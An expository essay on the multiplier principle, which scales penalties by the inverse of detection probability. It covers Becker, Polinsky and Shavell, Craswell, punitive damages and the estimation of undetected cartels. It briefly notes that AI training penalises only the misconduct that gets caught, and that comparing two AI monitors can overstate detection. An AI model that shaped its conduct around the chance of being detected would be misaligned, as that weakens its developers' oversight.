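# Scaling penalties by the inverse probability of detection

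## The rule that penalties should rise as detection falls

The multiplier principle is a rule for setting penalties when violators may escape punishment. The penalty equals the harm from the violation divided by the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers the violation, traces it to the violator and punishes it. If violators pay one time in four, each payment should be four times the harm. The rule comes from the economic analysis of law and is applied to crime, pollution and private lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to companies that build AI systems, since some of the harm from those systems is hard to trace to a developer. It also applies to training the systems, where a developer can penalise only the misconduct it catches.

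Visscher's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* gives several reasons why violators escape liability. A cancer patient may be unable to prove that a factory's chemical caused the disease, because the same cancer also arises naturally. The victim of a hit-and-run accident may never learn who was driving. When a loss is spread across many people, each may decide not to sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost, a problem economists call rational apathy. Some injurers also hide what they did.

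Suppose a firm is held liable for only one in four of its toxic leaks. Each leak does $6 million of damage, and a court that holds the firm liable orders it to pay exactly that sum, so the firm pays an average of $1.5 million per leak. To minimize its own costs, it will spend $1 million to prevent a leak but not $2 million, even though spending $2 million would spare its neighbours $6 million of damage. If the court ordered it to pay $24 million each time it was held liable, the average would rise to $6 million, and the firm would take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

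### Deriving the formula

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) gives the standard derivation. It starts by assuming strict liability, which requires injurers to pay for harm whether or not they were careless. It also assumes that violators are risk-neutral, meaning they regard a one-in-four chance of paying $4,000 as just as bad as paying $1,000 for certain.

Write *g* for the violator's gain from an act, *h* for the harm to others, *f* for the fine and *p* for the detection probability. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, or *pf*. A risk-neutral person commits the act if, and only if, *g* is greater than *pf*. People differ in how much they stand to gain, so let *z*(*g*) describe how gains are spread across the population, and let *e* be what the state spends on enforcement. Social welfare is then the gains of everyone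 who goes ahead, less the harm they do, less the cost of enforcement:

W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e, with the integral running from pf to infinity.

The fine does not appear as a cost because it only moves money from one party to another. It matters through the lower limit of the integral, which determines who goes ahead. Holding *p* and *e* fixed and differentiating with respect to the fine gives

dW/df = p (h − pf) z(pf).

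This is positive while the expected fine is below the harm and negative once it is above. Welfare therefore peaks where *pf* = *h*, and the best fine is

f* = h / p.

If the fine is lower than the harm divided by the probability of detection, some people will commit the harmful act even though they gain less than others lose, and a higher fine would deter them. A fine above that level also deters some people whose gain would outweigh the harm. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% probability of detection, for which the best fine is $4,000.

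This argument relies on strict liability. Under a fault-based rule, the exact size of the fine matters much less, because someone who takes the required precaution owes nothing. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a precaution costing $700 would prevent the $1,000 harm, and anyone who omits it is at fault. With detection at 25%, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution the cheaper choice. A fine of $40,000 has the same effect as one of $4,000, since spending $700 avoids either. Craswell (1999) observes in *Deterrence and Damages* that such a penalty could in theory rise to infinity without deterring anyone too much. That holds only if courts make no mistakes. If they sometimes punish people who complied, every increase in the penalty changes behaviour again, so the amount has to be right.

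### Craswell's toxic-waste example

Firms often choose between a more dangerous and a less dangerous way of running a plant, where neither is completely safe. In Craswell's example, a firm's operations carry a 1% risk of a leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations so that a leak would be just as likely but do only $5 million of damage. The change would reduce expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. The firm, however, compares its own expected payments with and without the change.

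| What the firm pays | Expected payment without the alteration | Expected payment with it | Firm's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm, after every leak | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| The harm, after one leak in four | $15,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| Four times the harm, after one leak in four | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose the alteration costs $6,000. A firm that pays for every leak makes the alteration, because doing so saves it $10,000 in damages. A firm that pays only the bare harm, after one leak in four, would save $2,500, so it declines. With a multiplier of four, the damages become $24 million and $20 million, the saving returns to $10,000, and the firm makes the alteration. It would still rightly turn down one costing $12,000, which is more than the saving.

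The 25% in this example stays the same whether or not the firm improves its plant. Craswell argues more broadly that in most legal settings better conduct also lowers the chance of punishment, which can make the multiplier too large or even unnecessary.

### From Beccaria and Bentham to Becker

Visscher finds an early instance of the idea in the laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian city, from about 2000 BC. An intruder caught by day in certain houses or fields paid ten shekels of silver, and one caught at night died. This reading may be generous, since night intruders were perhaps also more dangerous. The written theory starts in the eighteenth century. Craswell finds an early version in the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* and a more explicit one in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's maxim that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it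 should be." Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham, in 1789, with the formula itself or its equivalent. Economists then wrote almost nothing on the subject for nearly 180 years.

The economist who revived it in 1968 was Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, and the modern literature often cites him for the multiplier. His article has a wider aim. It treats crime, as Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, puts it, as an external effect, the economist's term for a cost that falls on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory. Becker asks which combination of detection and punishment makes society's total loss smallest. In his notation the loss is

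L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* the net damage from them and *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. The coefficient *b* is about zero for fines, because someone else receives the money, and above one for prison, because taxpayers bear a cost on top of the prisoner's.

Becker's section on fines gives two results in which the probability of conviction, *p*, is one. If catching offenders costs nothing, society can make conviction certain, and the fine should equal the marginal harm, meaning the harm from one more offence. If catching offenders costs something and conviction is still certain, the fine should equal the marginal harm plus the marginal cost of enforcement, so offenders also pay for their own capture. The first result follows from a more general condition, that the money value of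 the penalty to the offender should equal the marginal harm. For a risk-neutral offender that value is *pf*, where *f* is the fine, so the fine should equal the marginal harm divided by *p*, which is the multiplier formula.

Becker also corrects Bentham's maxim that punishment should be more severe when it is less certain. He writes that the maxim holds if something outside the analysis fixes the detection probability and society chooses only the punishment. When society chooses both, they often rise together, because a more damaging offence justifies more policing as well as a heavier sentence. American figures for seven felonies fit this pattern, though Becker says they contain a large error. The more serious felonies had higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. A heavy penalty therefore doesn't prove that detection is poor. A court or regulator can use the multiplier principle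 to set the penalty for a given detection probability, but the principle doesn't determine how much effort should go into looking for violations.

Becker argues that society could spend less on enforcement by cutting detection and raising fines in proportion. Police, judges and juries use up real resources, whereas a fine is a transfer. Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the expected fine, *pf*, so the number of offences would not change. Becker takes this to the limit, with a detection probability arbitrarily close to zero and a fine high enough to compensate. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine at 25% detection and a $10,000 fine at 10% both give an expected fine of $1,000, but the larger fine needs far less policing.

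Few economists accept that conclusion as practical advice, and Becker himself lists reasons to stop short of it. Some offenders like risk, and rare, heavy punishments deter them less than frequent, light ones. Juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is very harsh. A society may also dislike a system that punishes a few unlucky offenders severely and the rest not at all. Polinsky and Shavell add that when detection costs money, the expected fine should be somewhat below the harm. The extra offenses that slightly weaker enforcement allows benefit the offenders about as much as they harm others, so society loses almost nothing from them and saves money on enforcement. Even in theory, then, the fine should equal *h*/*p* only when the probability of detection is already fixed.

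### Punitive damages

In American civil cases, the multiplier appears mostly in arguments about punitive damages, which are damages beyond what compensates the victim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. An injurer who is certain to be held liable already has to pay for the full harm, so adding punitive damages would deter too much.

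Visscher explains that the multiplier gives total damages, and that the punitive part is what remains after subtracting compensation. If a leak causes $5 million in harm and the chance of liability is one in four, total damages are $20 million, of which $5 million compensates the victims and $15 million is punitive. Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly in *Mathias v. Accor* that a wrongdoer who is caught half the time should pay double when he is caught. Rhee discusses the case in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*.

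The rule fits poorly with existing law, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, because American courts consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. On the deterrence view, an outrageous act in front of witnesses may warrant no punitive damages, while an accounting practice that customers almost never notice may warrant large ones. Many people will find that hard to accept, and part of the disagreement is over whether damages should punish as well as deter. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages punish corporations well, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost and the culpable employees don't. They do accept a second reason for punitive damages, unrelated to the chance of escaping liability, which is to strip people of socially illicit gains from malicious acts.

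### Pricing an activity and stopping it

That exception points to a weakness in the derivation above, which counts the violator's gain as a gain to society. This is reasonable for a factory that pollutes while making something useful, but bizarre for a swindler. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving such gains out would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The law therefore needs one kind of penalty to put a price on useful activity that does some harm, and another to stop conduct that nobody should engage in at all.

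Keith Hylton's *Due Process and Punitive Damages* (2007) gives a numerical example. A business gains $1,000 from each transaction but may injure the other party, who then loses $100. Without precautions, the injury happens 75% of the time. Precautions costing $20 per transaction cut that to 25%. This reduces the expected loss by $50, so the precautions are worth buying. If every victim collects $100, a careless business expects to pay $75 per transaction and a careful one $45, including the $20 for precautions. The business therefore takes precautions and keeps trading.

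If only one victim in four collects, carelessness costs the business $18.75 per transaction and care costs $26.25, so the business stops taking precautions. Multiplying the damages by four, to $400, restores the original costs of $75 for carelessness and $45 for care. A much higher penalty is also harmful. In Hylton's version, where every victim collects, a penalty of $4,000 would cost even the careful business an expected $1,000 per transaction, which is its entire gain. The business would close, even though its trade is worth far more than the harm it does.

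For malicious injury, the calculation starts from the injurer's gain. Suppose the injurer does the same $100 of harm but makes $1,000 from it. Hylton would set the penalty at $1,000 or more, enough to wipe out the profit. If only one case in four is punished, the penalty has to exceed $4,000, the gain divided by the detection probability. Applying the multiplier to the harm instead would give a penalty of $400 and an expected penalty of $100, leaving the injurer with an average profit of $900. In theft the distinction hardly matters, because the thief gains what the victim loses. Hylton describes a repeat offender who takes $100 from each victim. To remove his profit, each successful suit has to cost him $200 if one victim in two sues, and $2,000 if one in twenty does.

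A regulator who wants to stop conduct can set the penalty with a less exact estimate of the detection probability than one who wants to price it. Pricing requires knowing the probability fairly exactly, since an error in either direction distorts what firms do. To stop the conduct, the regulator needs only a cautious estimate, low on detection and high on the gain, and can then add a margin. Hylton and Miceli (2002) accept in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that where conduct is inefficient for everyone who might engage in it, economics gives no reason to prefer a penalty equal to the harm over a larger one, perhaps an infinite one.

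It is hard to decide which conduct belongs in that class. Visscher would normally base damages on harm, and would use the injurer's gain only where that gain is socially illicit, because otherwise a penalty based on a gain larger than the harm deters too much. That seems the right default. But plenty of harmful activity is neither clearly useful nor clearly worthless, and the choice of basis can change the penalty tenfold, as it does with Hylton's numbers.

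### What the formula assumes

To apply the formula, the court or regulator must know the probability of detection. The violator must know it too because, as Craswell notes, deterrence depends on the firm's own belief about the chance of punishment. If the true chance is 25%, the formula sets damages at four times the harm, but a firm that believes the chance is 10% will expect to pay, on average, only 40% of the harm and will take too little care.

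The rule also works only if the probability of detection stays constant. That probability may change with the violator's conduct, and in civil cases it can also change with the penalty, because larger awards lead more victims to sue. Hylton and Miceli imagine an injury for which one victim in ten sues. If a court multiplies damages by ten to account for the other nine, all ten find it worthwhile to sue, and the injurer pays ten times the harm. Visscher concludes that the multiplier should fall as the number of suits rises.

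The penalty must also be allowed to rise as high as the formula requires. At a 1% detection probability, a $6 million leak calls for a $600 million penalty. In presenting the formula, Polinsky and Shavell add that when the violator's wealth is less than *h*/*p*, the best available fine is the violator's entire wealth, which still deters too little.

Finally, the violator must respond only to the expected penalty. A small chance of a large fine deters people who dislike risk more than a certain fine equal to its average. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore generally fine them less than *h*/*p*, both because a smaller fine is enough to deter them and because the risk is a burden on those who offend anyway. They find no simple formula for prison, since each sentence burdens society as well as the prisoner. The derivation also assumes that the violator either commits the act or refrains, so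 it leaves out firms that commit it and spend money hiding the evidence.

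## When worse conduct is easier to detect

Craswell argues that the chance of punishment usually falls as conduct improves, because prosecutors go after the worst offenders first and courts tend to give careful defendants the benefit of the doubt. If the firm in the leak example took precautions, it would then owe less after a leak and be less likely to have to pay at all. This lower chance of having to pay can offset some, all, or more than all of the deterrence lost through imperfect enforcement.

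Suppose the chance of liability after a leak is 25% if the firm takes no precautions, but only 10% if it does. As before, the risk of a leak is 1% either way, and the damage is $6 million without the precautions and $5 million with them. Under ordinary damages, with no multiplier, the firm expects to pay $15,000 without precautions (1% × 25% × $6 million) and $5,000 with them (1% × 10% × $5 million). The precautions reduce its expected payment by $10,000, which is also how much they reduce expected harm. The firm bears only a small part of the harm it does but still makes the right choice, because that choice depends only on the difference between the two expected payments.

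Craswell picked these numbers so that the two effects would cancel. Ordinary damages would deter too little if precautions lowered the chance of liability to 15%, and too much if they lowered it to 5%. The table shows what happens when a court adds a multiplier in the original case, where precautions lower the chance from 25% to 10%.

| Rule | Payment if liable, without and with precautions | Expected payment, without and with | Firm's saving from precautions |
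|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $6 million, $5 million | $15,000, $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Constant multiplier of four | $24 million, $20 million | $60,000, $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Constant multiplier of five | $30 million, $25 million | $75,000, $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Case-by-case multipliers of four and ten | $24 million, $50 million | $60,000, $50,000 | $10,000 |

A constant multiplier of four gives firms a reason to spend up to $40,000 on precautions that prevent $10,000 of harm, even though it matches the careless firm's 25% chance of liability and is well below the ten that the careful firm's 10% would call for. A legislature that based the multiplier on the average chance of liability would do worse. If a third of firms take the precautions, the average is 20%, which suggests a multiplier of five and raises the most a firm would spend to $50,000.

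The case-by-case multiplier avoids this by making each firm's expected payment equal to the expected harm from its own conduct. When a firm takes precautions, its chance of liability drops and its multiplier rises from four to ten. Craswell compares the increase to a tax on improvement, which cancels the extra reward the firm would otherwise get for being harder to punish and leaves only the reward for doing less harm.

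The result looks odd in court because a careful firm that is found liable pays $50 million, while a careless one pays $24 million. Before liability is decided, the careless firm still expects to pay more per leak, $6 million compared with $5 million for the careful firm. But the public sees the awards and not the probabilities, and may conclude that the careful firm behaved worse. Craswell replies that people would conclude this only if they misunderstood the purpose of the penalty, though he doesn't dismiss the worry. He also finds it very difficult to name a legal system that uses case-by-case multipliers.

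### Constant multipliers, treble damages and flat fines

A constant multiplier can give the right incentive if the legislature sets it low enough. Let *x* be the firm's level of precautions, *H*(*x*) the expected harm and *P*(*x*) the chance of punishment. With a constant multiplier *m*, the firm expects to pay *m* × *P*(*x*) × *H*(*x*). It adds precautions until the last dollar spent saves a dollar of expected payments, whereas society wants it to stop when the last dollar prevents a dollar of harm. The two points coincide when

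m* = H′(x*) / [H′(x*) P(x*) + H(x*) P′(x*)],

where *x*\* is the best level of precautions and the primes denote rates of change. If precautions don't affect the chance of punishment, *P*′ is zero and the formula reduces to 1/*P*, the traditional multiplier. If they lower it, the second term makes the denominator larger in size, and *m*\* is less than 1/*P*.

With only two options, the calculation simplifies to dividing the $10,000 reduction in expected harm by the amount that precautions would save the firm under ordinary damages. The next table shows the results for four cases, each with a 25% probability of detection without precautions. The last column gives the flat fine that would work equally well.

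| Chance of liability with precautions | Saving under ordinary damages | Best constant multiplier | Case-by-case multipliers | Best flat fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 | 4 and 4 | None works |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 | 4 and 5 | $20 million |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 | 4 and 10 | $6.7 million |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 | 4 and 20 | $5 million |

In the last row, even compensatory damages deter too much, and a firm that pays 80% of the harm has the right incentive. The best constant multiplier also depends on how much harm remains after the precautions. If the leak did $8 million of damage without precautions and $7 million with them, and the chance of liability fell from 25% to 20%, the multiplier would be 1.67 instead of two. The precautions would still prevent $1 million of damage, but a five-point drop in the chance of paying saves a firm more when the bill is larger.

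American antitrust law uses a constant multiplier of three, known as treble damages. In the 10% case, treble damages would give the firm a $30,000 incentive to take precautions worth $10,000. Tripling would be correct only if precautions lowered the chance of liability slightly, from 25% to about 23%. A multiplier of three may therefore be too high even when fewer than one violator in three pays. Comparing the multiplier with the detection rate alone, as people often do, does not show that it is too low.

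Under a flat fine, such as a fixed sum for running a stop sign, the violator owes the same amount however much harm results, so the only reward for better conduct is a smaller chance of paying. In the 20% case, precautions reduce the overall chance of a fine from 0.25% to 0.20%, so the fine has to be $20 million for that reduction to be worth $10,000. This is more than the $12 million and $10 million that firms would pay under the best constant multiplier, but less than the $24 million and $25 million they would pay under case-by-case multipliers. The required fine grows quickly as precautions do less to reduce the chance of liability. If they lowered it only from 25% to 24%, the fine would have to be $100 million, and if they didn't lower it at all, no flat fine would encourage precautions.

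### Where the responsiveness comes from

A violator pays only after someone notices the violation, someone brings a case, and a court finds the violator liable and sets an amount. Craswell considers how conduct affects each step. Detection often depends on luck. For example, whether a police officer is beside the road has nothing to do with how fast a particular driver is going. But investigators may work harder to trace a large leak than a small one.

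The decision to bring a case depends heavily on how serious the conduct is. Police are more likely to stop a driver who is thirty miles an hour over the limit than one who is five over. Private victims have no public duty to pursue the worst offenders, but they have more reason to sue when their losses are larger, because the awards are larger too.

The violator's conduct affects findings of liability most under negligence, where the violator pays only if that conduct fell short of a standard. Hylton and Miceli describe the negligence rule as having a sort of built-in multiplier. In the earlier example, a business's precautions cut the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, preventing an expected $50 of harm. If the negligence rule is applied perfectly, a careless business expects to pay $75 and a careful one pays nothing. Precautions therefore save the business an expected $75 while preventing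 an expected $50 of harm, as if the court had multiplied damages by one and a half.

The amount of damages courts award can also vary with conduct. Suppose courts hold both firms in the leak example liable 25% of the time, but resolve doubts about the size of the loss against careless defendants. They charge the careless firm $5 million for its $6 million in damage and the careful firm only $1 million for its $5 million. The expected payments are $12,500 and $2,500, so taking care again saves a firm $10,000. The incentive to take care is still correct even though both firms underpay.

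This analysis assumes that worse conduct is easier to punish, but Craswell notes in passing that serious offenders may also try harder to conceal what they did. If the careless firm faced a 10% chance of liability and the careful firm 25%, ordinary damages would cost them an expected $6,000 and $12,500, so the firm would lose money by taking precautions. A constant multiplier would increase that loss. Case-by-case multipliers of ten for the careless firm and four for the careful one would still work, provided the court knew both probabilities.

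### Violators who are harder to catch

The chance of punishment also differs between people who behave in the same way. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1993), in *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, find that this variation can undermine Becker's argument for very high fines and very little detection. The argument necessarily holds only if the authority knows, before it spends anything on investigation, how hard each person will be to catch. If it finds out afterwards, or never, the best penalty may be below the maximum.

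Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm and no offender can pay more than $10,000. Inspectors catch half of the conspicuous offenders and a tenth of the elusive ones. An authority that could tell the two groups apart in advance could watch the conspicuous group less, so that it caught only a tenth of them too, and fine everyone $10,000. It can't make that saving if the same patrols cover both groups, but it can still vary the fine after an arrest, charging elusive offenders $10,000 and conspicuous ones $2,000. If it can't tell them apart even then, it needs a single fine. A fine of $2,000 gives elusive offenders an expected penalty of only $200, while a fine of $10,000 gives conspicuous ones an expected penalty of $5,000, five times the harm.

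Companies differ in similar ways. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, points out that some plant designs are intrinsically easier to inspect than others. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* argues more generally that a single regulatory tool can deter some people too much and others too little. Its proposed remedies include combining tools whose effects vary in opposite directions across people and increasing detection, which can be better than imposing large fines.

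A court that sets a separate multiplier for each violator has to avoid hindsight, because every defendant in front of it has been caught. If the court estimated the probability of liability from the particular evidence the defendant left, the estimate would always be 100 percent and the multiplier would be one. Craswell proposes estimating the probability from what the defendant knew when it chose how careful to be. The court may add facts that emerged later only if they were as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

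### Litigation costs

The cost of bringing a case changes the best penalty even when the probability of detection is constant. For public enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell add the state's cost of imposing the fine, *k*, to the usual formula, giving *h*/*p* + *k*. With a $1,000 harm, a 25% detection probability and a $500 cost, the best fine is $4,500. The offender then expects to pay $1,125, which covers the $1,000 harm and the state's expected cost of $125. The formula leaves out the offender's own legal bills because the offender already pays them.

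Private lawsuits are more complicated because the penalty affects how many victims sue. Hylton and Miceli compare two multipliers. The first is meant to make injurers bear the full cost of their carelessness, including the victims' legal costs. The second is meant to minimise the total cost to society of injuries, precautions and lawsuits. They show that the second is always lower.

Their numerical example, based on earlier work by Steven Shavell, has the same $100 injury and the same $20 precautions. A lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims can sue, businesses take precautions, and the total expected cost is $20 for precautions plus a quarter of $222 for the injury and both sides' legal costs, or $75.50. If nobody can sue, businesses take no precautions, and the total expected cost to society is three-quarters of $100, or $75, which is fifty cents lower. Any multiplier below 0.61 therefore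 minimises total cost, because it makes the award too small to justify a suit.

For full deterrence in the same example, Hylton and Miceli give a multiplier of 1.38, which applies to the injurer's entire bill, including its own legal fees. Courts multiply only the damages, so the equivalent multiplier is 1.61. This agrees with the $61 that Hylton and Miceli would add to the award if the court used addition instead. Either way, full deterrence requires raising damages, although minimising total cost requires cutting them by more than a third.

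In Hylton and Miceli's simulations, the fully deterring multiplier keeps rising as lawsuits become more expensive, while the cost-minimising multiplier rises at first and then falls towards zero. The cost-minimising multiplier stayed at about two or below in the cases they plotted, although it went higher when precautions were very cheap. They conclude that treble damages are unlikely to minimise social cost. Using RAND Corporation data, mostly from the 1980s, they put the fully deterring multiplier for American accident law at roughly two. They found no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call these estimates preliminary.

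Economics alone can't settle which goal a court should adopt. The cheaper rule sometimes leaves injured people without a remedy because their losses are too small to be worth a trial. Hylton and Miceli acknowledge that anyone who thinks the main purpose of civil law is to correct wrongs will prefer the higher multiplier.

### When the traditional multiplier is still the best choice

Craswell concludes that the traditional multiplier is sufficient for good deterrence but rarely necessary. The case for it is clearest when detection is a matter of chance and almost always leads to punishment. The probability of punishment then doesn't depend on how badly the violator behaved, so the best constant multiplier is the same as the case-by-case multiplier.

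The level of the expected payment also matters when the law needs to influence how much of an activity takes place, as well as how carefully people do it. In the 10% example, ordinary damages lead the firm to take precautions, but a careful firm then expects to pay only $5,000 for operations that do $50,000 of expected harm. If the plant earns $30,000 after its other costs, the firm keeps it open even though it should close. A case-by-case multiplier corrects this by making the firm expect to pay the full $50,000, but only under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard pays nothing, whatever the multiplier.

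The traditional rule also requires less information. A court needs only the harm and the probability of punishment, and it can estimate both roughly. To find the best constant multiplier, someone must also estimate how each would have changed if the violator had behaved slightly better or worse, and evidence of this is scarce. A legislature can commission studies and adjust a constant multiplier over time, but it must decide in advance which cases should share one, since the right multiplier for malpractice is unlikely to suit defective products. Craswell favours the traditional case-by-case rule where a judge or jury has to do the calculation anyway, and one of the alternatives where a central body can do it better or where something prevents very large penalties.

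Large case-by-case penalties give both sides a reason to fight over the probability of punishment. With $5 million of harm, a defendant who persuades the court that this probability was 25% and not 20% reduces the award from $25 million to $20 million. That saves $5 million, as much as the defendant could save by winning outright in a system without multipliers. Customers may also bear some of the cost of these penalties. If product defects do $5 million of harm and injured buyers win a quarter of the time, ordinary damages add $1.25 million to what buyers pay for the product, and a multiplier of four raises that to $5 million. In return, each buyer gets a small chance of a much larger award, which Craswell likens to a lottery ticket that most people would rather not buy.

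## Estimating how much harm goes undetected

To apply the multiplier, a regulator has to know how many violations it missed, but its files contain only the ones it punished. Suppose it penalised 40 leaks last year. If there were 160 leaks in all, the detection probability was 25% and the multiplier is four. The regulator would have the same 40 files if there had been 800 leaks, but the probability would then be 5% and the multiplier twenty.

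Nor can the regulator learn much from a rise or fall in the number of cases. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, studies cartels, which are secret agreements between competing firms to fix prices or divide up customers. He writes the number of firms caught as

C = (1 − ω) p N,

where *N* is the number of firms that would profit from colluding, *ω* is the share of them that the law deters, and *p* is the detection probability for the rest. With 1,000 such firms, an authority that deters 60% and catches 10% of the others has 40 cases. If it later deters 80% and catches 20% of the others, it still has 40 cases, although it has halved the offending and doubled its detection rate.

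Some authorities have to choose a detection probability anyway. Peru's competition commission divides a cartel's illegal profit by this probability, and *Probability of cartel detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) traces the values it has used. Early decisions assumed anything from 30% to 100%. Guidelines in 2013 recommended 41% to 60%, the commission moved to a range of 15% to 60% in 2017, and a 2021 decree narrowed the range to 26% to 54%. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of where the ranges came from. Under the 2017 range, a cartel that made $1 million could owe from $1.7 million to $6.7 million, depending on features of the case such as whether a member had confessed.

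### Inferring detection from how long cartels last

In 1991, Bryant and Eckard proposed a way to estimate the detection rate using only the dates on which known cartels began and ended. Their model assumes that the authorities catch cartels at a constant yearly rate, *λ*, and that nothing else ends them. The average cartel then lasts 1/*λ* years, so the estimate of *λ* is roughly the number of cartels divided by the total years they lasted. If five cartels lasted 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 years, there were five detections in 40 cartel-years, or 12.5% a year.

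Bryant and Eckard applied the method to American price-fixing cases. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) repeated it for the European Union, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) repeated it for Spain. Galano and García Oré did the same for Peru.

| Study | Cartels | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | United States, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
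| Combe and colleagues | European Union, 1969–2007 | 12.9–13.3% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Galano and García Oré | Peru, 1992–2024 | 18–31% |

The figures are fairly close, but the studies share the same assumptions and so could share the same errors. Cartels also collapse because members cheat or quarrel. Harrington and Wei (2017), whose work García-Verdugo and colleagues review, point out that the method can't separate these collapses from detections. If five of the 12.5 percentage points in the example were collapses, the detection rate would be 7.5%. Most of these studies therefore treat their results as upper limits.

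The sample is also a problem because it contains only detected cartels. Harrington and Wei calculate that the average life of detected cartels could overstate the average for all cartels by up to 10%, or understate it by up to 15%, which is a modest error. The assumption that the rate is constant over several decades is also doubtful, because the rate depends on how much the state spends on enforcement, as Polinsky and Shavell emphasise.

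An authority can also misuse a correct estimate by applying these yearly rates to a cartel's total profit. García-Verdugo and colleagues give the rule that a fine deters if it is at least the annual illegal profit divided by the annual probability of detection. At 12.5%, deterring a cartel that makes $1 million a year takes a fine of at least $8 million. The average cartel in the example lasts eight years, so this fine equals its total profit. Dividing that total by 12.5% would give a fine of $64 million. To scale up the total profit, the authority would need the probability that a cartel is ever punished. The lifetime model doesn't provide this probability, because it assumes that the authorities eventually catch every cartel.

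### Comparing two sets of catches

Ecologists have a similar problem counting animals they never see, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They trap some animals, mark them, release them and set the traps again. The share of marked animals in the second catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time.

Suppose two inspectors, A and B, search the same factories separately for illegal discharges. A finds 40, B finds 50, and ten discharges are on both lists. B therefore found a quarter of the discharges that A found. If B also found a quarter of all discharges, B's 50 imply a total of 200. The general formula is

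N = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds on both lists.

The inspectors found 40 and 50 discharges, ten of which were the same, so together they found 80 different ones. The estimated detection probability is 80 out of 200, or 40%, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the overlap. With seven shared finds, the estimated total would have been 286, and with thirteen it would have been 154.

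The calculation assumes that the discharges A found are no easier for B to spot than any others. The table shows what happens when they are easier to spot.

| Actual situation | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every discharge equally easy to find | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, plus 200 that neither can find | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 400 |
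| 100 conspicuous, 300 well hidden | 80 | 80 | 28 | 229 | 400 |

In the middle row, the factories make half of their discharges at night, when neither inspector is working. The inspectors' lists don't change, so the estimate stays at 200. The true detection probability is 20%, so the multiplier should be five.

In the last row, each inspector finds half of the conspicuous discharges and a tenth of the hidden ones. Because both tend to find the conspicuous ones, their lists overlap a lot and the search looks more thorough than it was. Together they found 132 discharges, which is 58% of the estimated total but only 33% of the true one. The regulator would therefore use a multiplier of 1.7 instead of 3. A developer that compares two monitors of an AI system can make the same mistake. If the inspectors instead divide the factories between them, they share few finds and the estimated total is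 too high.

Ormosi applies a more elaborate version to the European Commission's cartel cases, treating each year of enforcement as a new round of trapping. His data cover 492 firms in 110 cases, with 94 repeat offenders. The model gives each firm a probability *p* of capture in a given year, and a probability *φ* of staying catchable from one year to the next. For a firm that the Commission caught in year 1, missed in year 2 and caught again in year 3, the probability of that history after the first capture is

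φ₁ (1 − p₂) φ₂ p₃.

Ormosi then finds the values of *p* and *φ* that make the histories of all 492 firms most likely. Unlike the lifetime method, this lets the detection rate change from year to year.

The estimated rate was below 20% in 16 of the 21 years from 1985 to 2005. It fell from 43% in 1992 to 2% in 1993, and it was zero in seven of the years. Much of this variation probably comes from the small number of repeat captures in any single year. The published version (Ormosi, 2014) extends the data to 2009, and García-Verdugo and colleagues summarise its result as a rate usually between 10% and 20%.

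These estimates are also upper limits, because they come from firms that the Commission caught at least once, and firms that it never caught were presumably harder to catch. After a capture, only 29% of firms stayed catchable into the following year, compared with 88% in later years. The others may have closed, stopped colluding or learned to hide it better, and the model can't distinguish between these outcomes. Whether a firm reformed or now conceals its cartel matters greatly for deterrence.

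All these methods count cartels or firms, but the multiplier is meant to make violators pay for harm. If undetected cartels do more harm than detected ones, the share of harm that goes unpunished is larger than the share of cartels that go unpunished. Davies and Ormosi estimate, on cautious assumptions, that undetected cartel harm is at least twice as large as detected harm. At most a third of the harm that cartels actually do would then be detected, which implies a multiplier of at least three on the total harm.

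### When scrutiny suddenly increases

Another way to estimate undetected fraud is to see how much more is found when scrutiny suddenly increases. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales use the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If they had been no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

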